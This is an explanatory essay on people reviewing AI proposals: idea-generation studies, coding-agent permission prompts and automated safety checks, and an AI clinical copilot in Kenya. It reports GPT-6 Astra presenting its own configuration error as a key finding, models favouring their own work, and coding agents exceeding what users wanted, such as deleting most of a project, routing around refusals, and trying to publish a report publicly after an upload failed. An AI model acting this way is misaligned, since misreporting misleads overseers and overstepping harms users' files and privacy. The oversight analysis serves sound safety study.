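| Source of ideas | Average purchase intent | Number in the top 40 | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4, same instructions (100) | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% |
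| GPT-4, with six good examples (100) | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% |

An AI idea was seven times as likely as a student's to reach the top tenth. A company that will develop only one product can discard the other ideas, so this matters more to it than the quality of the average idea.

GPT-4 might have won by writing better sales pitches, which would be a mild form of manipulation. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. Purchase intent rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers point out that MBA students are probably better at pitching than most people, so GPT-4's style might still have an advantage over an ordinary person's. The study also measured survey answers rather than purchases, and it used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is very old by now.

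However, the AI's ideas were less varied. The researchers measured this by converting each idea into a set of coordinates, so that ideas with similar meanings lay close together. For example, an adjustable book holder lies near an adjustable laptop stand, and both are far from a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. GPT-4's ideas lay closer together than the students' did. The researchers found the same pattern in data from three earlier studies, with differences ranging from small to very large.

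A set of similar ideas covers few of the options, even if each idea is good. Newer models produced more varied ideas than GPT-4, but less varied ones than people did. Asking the model to reason step by step helped, as did giving it random personas or design constraints. As the number of ideas requested rose from 100 to 1,000, the AI's coverage kept improving and almost reached the human level, though it still had difficulty with some kinds of idea that people had explored.

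Giving a model more attempts works well for ideas that are merely uncommon. If it has a 1% chance of producing a certain kind of idea on each attempt, it will almost certainly produce one in 1,000 attempts. If the chance is one in 100,000, there is only about a 1% chance that 1,000 attempts will produce one, and people are then a better source of that idea than another 1,000 attempts.

One particularly successful method divided the job of proposing between people, who identified needs that no product met, and the AI, which invented ways to meet them. The dispatcher could do something similar by telling the AI that two of the shops can't open tomorrow without milk, instead of asking it for a route. This would give the AI information that may not be in the fleet's data, and still let it search for an answer the dispatcher wouldn't have found.

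### Do different models have different ideas?

Using several companies' models should help if each misses different ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling the models' ideas did increase variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models out of their usual ideas. Some made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still converged on similar solutions, most of them digital or technological. Both findings could be true, since a pool can be more varied than any one model's ideas and still leave out many others. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, add that using two remedies for the same cause of low variety takes more resources without helping more, so it makes more sense to combine remedies that work differently.

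In the largest study of AI ideas, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the question and background from recent scientific papers, without the papers' own hypotheses, and asked for new hypotheses. Some of the results were rated by 6,749 scientists who had written the papers. Models that answer without a reasoning stage produced very similar hypotheses, while models that reason first produced more varied ones, which suggests that the narrowness found in older systems can be partly fixed. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so the gain from pooling may come from using several models, whoever made them.

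However, every model proposed null hypotheses (that something has no effect) less often than people did, and scientists don't propose many either. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from published papers, which mostly report positive results. They didn't test practical plans, but the equivalent would be an AI that seldom suggests doing nothing. That would be a serious gap, because doing nothing is often the fallback the reviewer should compare the other options against.

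### Seeing the AI's ideas first

An AI could also reduce coverage by changing what people think of. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, such as the claim that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

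People who had the AI from the start submitted ideas that overlapped much more with the AI's than people who drafted their own first (0.899 against 0.648, on a measure of shared words where 1 is the maximum). They also had fewer ideas, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.063), and the variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. Part of the difference in overlap follows from the design, because people who drafted first had to submit ideas they wrote before seeing the AI's. The experiment shows that drafting first preserves some independent ideas, but it is weaker evidence that seeing the AI's ideas stops people from having their own. Drafting first took about two minutes longer.

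Other studies disagree about whether AI narrows people's thinking. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes one experiment in which AI made people less fixated on their existing ideas and another, by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, in which AI images made designers more fixated. The designers shifted from fixating on the examples they were given to fixating on the AI's images, and they produced fewer and less varied ideas.

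The kind of help the AI gives seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared an AI that asks questions with one that makes suggestions. Questions broadened people's ideas, while suggestions narrowed them in a standard test of finding uses for objects but not in a second experiment about new products. According to the paper, this is because inventing a product requires people to find a real need first, so they treat a suggestion as a starting point. This fits the success of having people supply the needs. The study also suggests a version of the human-proposes design that few of the earlier studies tried, in which the AI asks the dispatcher questions, such as which vehicles are nearby and who could work late, without proposing or evaluating actions.

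A group may not do better with AI even if each of its members does. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI ideas made writers' stories more creative on average but more similar to each other. A single dispatcher has no reason to worry about this, but a company with forty depots might, because its dispatchers used to make different mistakes and learn from one another's better plans.

### A counterexample anyone can check

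Poor judgement limits the value of a wide search, as the formal models showed. Some of the best exceptions come from mathematics. In July 2026, the AI system Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. It says that if such a map can be undone near every point, meaning that nearby starting points never land in the same place, then it can be undone everywhere. To refute it in three dimensions, someone needs only one map that meets this condition but sends two distant points to the same place.

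The AI's map does this. It sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The formula for the third coordinate of the result is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃

At the first point, every term is zero. At the second, the terms are 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which also add up to zero. The other two coordinates take a little more arithmetic. One more calculation gives the map's Jacobian determinant, which shows whether the map can be undone near a point. The determinant must be a nonzero constant, and it is −2.

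Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the check "extremely quick" but the map "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map like this could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. Each of the map's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

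Checking is much easier here because the conjecture makes a claim about every map of a certain kind, so a single exception disproves it. The checker doesn't have to repeat the search, or know how many maps the AI tried or why. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

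This removes most of the drawbacks of an AI-proposes design. The AI can search widely because the check rejects every wrong answer, however good it looks. The reviewer's workload hardly grows, since a computer can do the checking. People still decided which question was worth asking, and the announcement credits a mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting it.

### Why most plans have no such check

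The dispatcher can use software to check parts of a plan this way, such as whether the drivers stay within their legal hours and the lorry has room for the load. But, like a proof checker, the software can't confirm anything outside its data, such as whether the last shop's manager will still want to use the company next year. There is also no single calculation that shows a plan is the best one available. The most reliable test is to carry out the plan, but by then the food has either stayed cold or spoiled. Even then, the dispatcher learns little about the plans they rejected.

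*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. Most of the studies were about small language models, so others could check the results by running the code. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) adds that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

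A program can also run without errors and still answer the wrong question. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The 22% figure was correct, so rerunning the code would have confirmed it.

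Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are one organisation's tasks and standards, and the models did best on clearly defined work in the earlier round, so the result doesn't conflict with the success in mathematics.

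Even with a clear measure of success, a proposer can miss good options. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This is an early result based on a single method, but it suggests that checking proposals helps only if the proposer comes up with good ones.

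### What this means for each role

A chess master can reasonably rely on first attempts because a master's first idea is usually good. Relying on an AI's first attempt wastes its main advantage as a proposer, which is that producing another hundred ideas takes almost no effort. Even with a capable model, accepting the first plan may cover fewer good options than the model's ability suggests. A user who wants broader coverage therefore has to ask for it, for example by requiring plans of different kinds or by supplying needs and constraints that the AI wouldn't have considered.

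For a wider set of options to help, the reviewer must also be willing to accept unusual ones. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered these less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. Some of this preference may be sound, since the scientists knew their subjects well. But it means a reviewer will probably reject some of the best ideas from a wide search, and searching more widely won't fix this.

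AI judges can't easily replace human ones. None of the three that Bao and colleagues tested in detail, all 2025 models, had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. When one of them, a research agent built on o4-mini, predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel, it was right 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training a small model on the scientists' ratings raised the figure to 69% in biology, so an AI can learn some of this judgement.

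An AI's preference for its own work causes the most trouble when the AI both adds options and scores them. If people write every option, the AI has none of its own to favour. But in the mixed design, where the dispatcher drafts a plan and the AI adds others, an AI that also ranks them may put a good human plan below a worse one of its own. The dispatcher could have a different model rank the plans, or have the AI rewrite them all in one style first. Rewriting barely changed how people rated the students' product ideas, but none of these studies tested whether it makes an AI judge fairer.

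Scientists already switch between the two designs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that they often ask it what to investigate when they are exploring. Once they are working on a specific question, they usually supply the idea and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. This division makes sense in one respect, because a bad suggestion does little harm at the exploring stage, while missing a good one may do a lot. But it also means that people see the AI's ideas first when their own ideas vary most.

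Published research may already show signs of this. Bao and colleagues examined the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share that reported no null results had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many other things happened to research in those years, so the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the change.

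## Coding agents: people approving actions an AI proposes

Few practical plans can be checked as quickly and completely as a mathematical counterexample, so someone usually has to read what the AI proposes and decide whether to approve it. Programmers who use coding agents do this all day. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have millions of users. Most of the laboratory experiments on over-reliance lasted one short session, whereas a programmer using a coding agent can face hundreds of decisions in a day.

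### Allow or refuse

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code and proposes a command, such as one that installs a missing package or deletes a folder of old results. The software pauses and shows the command in a permission prompt. The user can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and ask not to see similar prompts again. If the user allows the command, the agent reads the output and proposes the next one. If the user refuses, the agent itself usually proposes another way to do the task.

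Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for single prompts and warned of approval fatigue.

The 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were harmful. The steps people take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

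### One dangerous command per session

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the commands to its automated check, an AI model that judges each command in place of the user, and the check blocked 89% of them.

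The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added almost nothing to the check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but it can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Asking less often might bring a tired reviewer's refusal rate back up to 17%, which is still very poor. The two rates also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the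 ones who clicked fastest.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no personal files to lose. A developer with a week's unsaved work on the machine would probably read more carefully. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since a week later it made the automated check the default for most individual and small-team users. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use the check produce about 25% more code changes.

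The 89% means little without the rate of false alarms, because a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

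Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI graded the harm.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The study gives good reason to think the check beats a typical person clicking through prompts, but it doesn't show that the check beats a person who reads each command properly.

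### Evidence from outside the company

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents losing, damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't told the user enough to make a sensible decision (a few reports involved both). One Cursor user switched off the protection against deletion so that the agent could tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

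Approving a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains, even though the command looks routine. In this simplest form of the informed oversight problem, the agent may have written the script, but the reviewer sees only its name. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show just the raw command on a single line. Reading such a prompt carefully would often be no more useful than skimming it.

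The 290 reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about serious failures and not about sessions that go well. The software's safeguards contributed to the incident in 218 of the reports, about twice as many as the user's review did.

Practitioners describe the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver work.

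About 77% of the survey's respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it doesn't help when a dangerous request looks harmless, as in the script example.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving its commands, such as one that deletes a folder. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

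Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing of such problems presumably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives little support for warnings as a remedy. Layton and colleagues similarly doubted that telling pilots to be more suspicious would help.

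### Rules written in advance

A user who clicks "always allow" may simply be tired of prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used the button just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. As a remedy, the paper tests narrower approvals, so that "always" covers one folder or one recipient and not everything the tool can do. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since it could mistake fatigue for preference.

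People might do better to write their rules before the agent starts, when they have time to think. In this mixed design, a person sets limits and the AI looks for a plan within them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested it on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

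The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI checks first | Own rules |
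|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unwanted action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules, so the rules weren't too permissive. They chose "ask" for 114, which postponed the decision until the agent proposed an action, and then they usually approved it. Participants in this group had approved by hand 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran.

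It is unclear why they said yes so much more often than the other groups. People who had chosen "never" didn't see prompts for that category, so those who did see them may already have been more relaxed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the people who chose "never", 60% of unwanted actions ran in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk.

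Some of the "unwanted" actions were also fairly welcome. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Excluding that call, the approval rates for the first and third groups are 32% and 61%, so the gap remains.

The day was imaginary and nobody's money was at stake. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, although the result was similar without them. The difference between the rules group and the group with the AI check wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that people given three broad choices mostly pick "ask", which postpones the decision, but not that rules are a bad idea. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without blocking any necessary ones, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have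 known this in advance, and "ask" must have seemed cautious.

### When asking more often is less safe

"Ask" would be the cautious answer if each question cost nothing. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer for whom questions have a cost. The probability that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to request C. After that, each request lowers the probability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

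Asking a reviewer to approve an action therefore makes that action safer but makes the reviewer worse at judging later ones. Suppose a reviewer past capacity still catches 80% of dangerous actions, and the agent asks about a command with a 1% chance of being dangerous. Asking reduces the expected number of dangerous actions that run by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But if 20 more requests follow, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the extra tiredness lowers the reviewer's catch rate by 2 percentage points, asking also adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.04 to that number. Letting the command run without asking would have been safer.

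Turan had an AI score 125 possible actions for risk, then simulated what happens when the software asks only about those above a threshold. The best threshold depends on the reviewer's capacity:

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if it asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
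| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this is a model, not a study of people. The formula makes the simulated reviewer tire, so the simulation isn't evidence that real reviewers do. Turan labeled about two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The model contributes the reasoning behind a surprising conclusion, that requiring approval for every action can let more harm through than requiring it for only some.

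Anthropic's experiment supports Turan's idea that reviewers become less reliable as they answer more questions, but not the assumption that they start out perfect. Fresh testers caught about 17%. If real reviewers are that unreliable from the start, giving them questions they can answer matters more than choosing the right number of questions.

### Twice as much code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the conclusion suggested above, that overloaded reviewers should let through more bad work. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes for others to review before it joins the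 shared code.

The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, and by the end the company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the work, so the load on each one doubled. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise.

Reviewers coped by reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

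So reviewers did become less attentive, much as expected from the fatigue argument, but the expected harm didn't appear. The AI's code may have had few problems, or tests and AI reviewers may have caught the ones that people no longer caught. Human reviews may also never have caught much.

Reversals may also miss some kinds of harm. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't capture outages, unnoticed defects or hard-to-maintain code. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, and the data can't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. The study covers 196,212 pull requests, so a handful of disastrous ones would hardly change the share reversed. He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually well prepared, with no limits on its developers' use of AI tools.

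The study is about code, but much of the worry about permission prompts is about commands. Developers can test a bad code change before release and usually reverse it afterwards, but a command that deletes the only copy of a file takes effect at once. Light review is probably a reasonable risk when mistakes are easy to undo. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues already seem to accept that they can't read everything, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write.

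### Approving the plan

Asking users to approve whole plans instead of single commands reduces the number of questions and makes each one easier to understand. A programmer may not know whether a particular command is safe, but can usually tell whether "rewrite the login page from scratch" is what they wanted. Users reject plans about 13 times as often as single commands. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that they would catch a harmful one. But it is good evidence that they read plans and are willing to reject them.

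Rejecting a plan also achieves more than refusing a single command, because it can rule out a whole approach instead of one step. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. At the planning stage, the agent also hasn't done any work that the user would have to throw away. In the setter model's terms, the reviewer has a better fallback and is freer to refuse.

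Plan review can fail because the agent may not do what the plan describes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the plan to upload the report, because the danger appeared only when the upload failed and Claude improvised.

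Plan review therefore needs a way to detect departures from the plan. Developers seem to want this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, some developers reported stepping in when an agent changes more than they asked for. Of these, 59% wanted the agent to stop and check when it left the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

Users can also review an agent's work at the end of the task. Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's changes to files in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. The user sees which files changed instead of guessing from the commands. The system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. The user could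 still reject them, but a busy user might miss them. The system can't recall an email or a payment.

### When an AI does the judging too

With the automated check, one AI proposes each command and another approves or blocks it. The user writes the request and usually looks at the result. If the check blocks a command, the agent tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

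The check doesn't get tired as a human reviewer does, and the agent can't argue for a bad command, because the check sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the check did worse on the actions that had gone too far. Human reviewers may still want those explanations. One developer in the survey by Wu and colleagues asked for agents that explain clearly what they have changed before requesting approval.

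In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows, so making the check better at judging danger wouldn't solve the problem. That is a reason to refer doubtful cases to the user. But in Yan's experiment the AI passed all seven unwanted actions to people, who approved 46% of them. Blocking such actions is stricter than referring them to the user, but it will sometimes stop an action the user wanted.

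The check may also share the agent's blind spots, as a critic can when it is similar to the planner. The version that Anthropic first described ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude model was judging the actions of other Claude models. The comparison with the human testers doesn't address this, because it used clearly dangerous commands. A person might still catch mistakes that both models miss, but 13.6% is a weak basis for relying on a person to do so.

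For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. A person who follows this advice will make fewer but more important decisions, which should help with fatigue but will also leave them with less practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight needs, a concern they trace to Bainbridge's work on industrial operators. If they are right, the people reviewing the most dangerous commands will be out of the habit of reading them.

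## Clinics in Kenya: an AI checking plans that clinicians propose

A programmer who approves an AI's command without reading it lets the AI's mistake through. When the person writes the plan and the AI checks it, the person's mistake can still get through if they ignore the AI's objection. Some of the best evidence on how often people ignore these objections comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, use a tool called AI Consult that checks their work during the visit.

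### A traffic light in the patient's record

The clinical officer types the patient's complaint, examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines into an electronic record. Each time they finish a field, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to the language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds. Green means no concern, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the plan unchanged.

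In one example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The tool flagged that the diagnosis left out the anaemia, and the clinician added it.

AI Consult is a critiquing system, like the blood-bank software, but it also suggests tests and treatments. It can show an alert about the patient's history before the clinician has written a diagnosis.

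### Why the software stopped waiting to be asked

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to press the button, so Obong'o and colleagues recommend designs that don't depend on clinicians asking for advice.

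Even when clinicians asked for advice, they often didn't use it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The advice changed nothing in 62% of them. In 362 visits, the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

In the same study, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. This may be because some of the harmful advice endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made, so they could follow it by doing nothing, while following helpful advice usually meant changing something.

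The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Penda first considered checking the plan only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Their discomfort fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that people trust an adviser less after seeing the adviser's mistake corrected.

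### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports Penda and OpenAI's joint study of the new version. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

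Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer in every 14. These are large effects for a tool that only comments, but two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

The effect on patients was less clear. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

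The doctors also rated the clinicians' notes rather than the visits themselves. The tool encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, notes written with it were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care might therefore reflect better record-keeping.

### A trial whose figures point both ways

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the randomised trial, which included 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

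Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

The raw and adjusted figures can disagree because the trial assigned clinicians to the two groups, and the groups didn't see the same mix of patients at each clinic. Here is an invented example with two clinics, the first of which has sicker patients:

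| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Second clinic | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,200 (2.0%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of the patients in its group came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. The split of patients in the real trial was about as uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

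The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it is the better guide. Its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Public accounts of the trial give different figures. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease. Both add that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but someone who read only one of them would be misled about which direction the evidence points.

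The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Better records and the same patients

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits gave higher ratings to the work of clinicians with the tool. These clinicians had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients or managed high blood pressure and malnutrition.

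One explanation is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does, so better decisions change few outcomes. Another is that the records improved more than the care did. An experiment in Nigeria tested the second explanation more directly.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers at two clinics draft a plan for each patient, read an AI's comments and revise the plan if they wanted to. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. The rate was about one percentage point lower after the AI's comments, a difference that could be due to chance.

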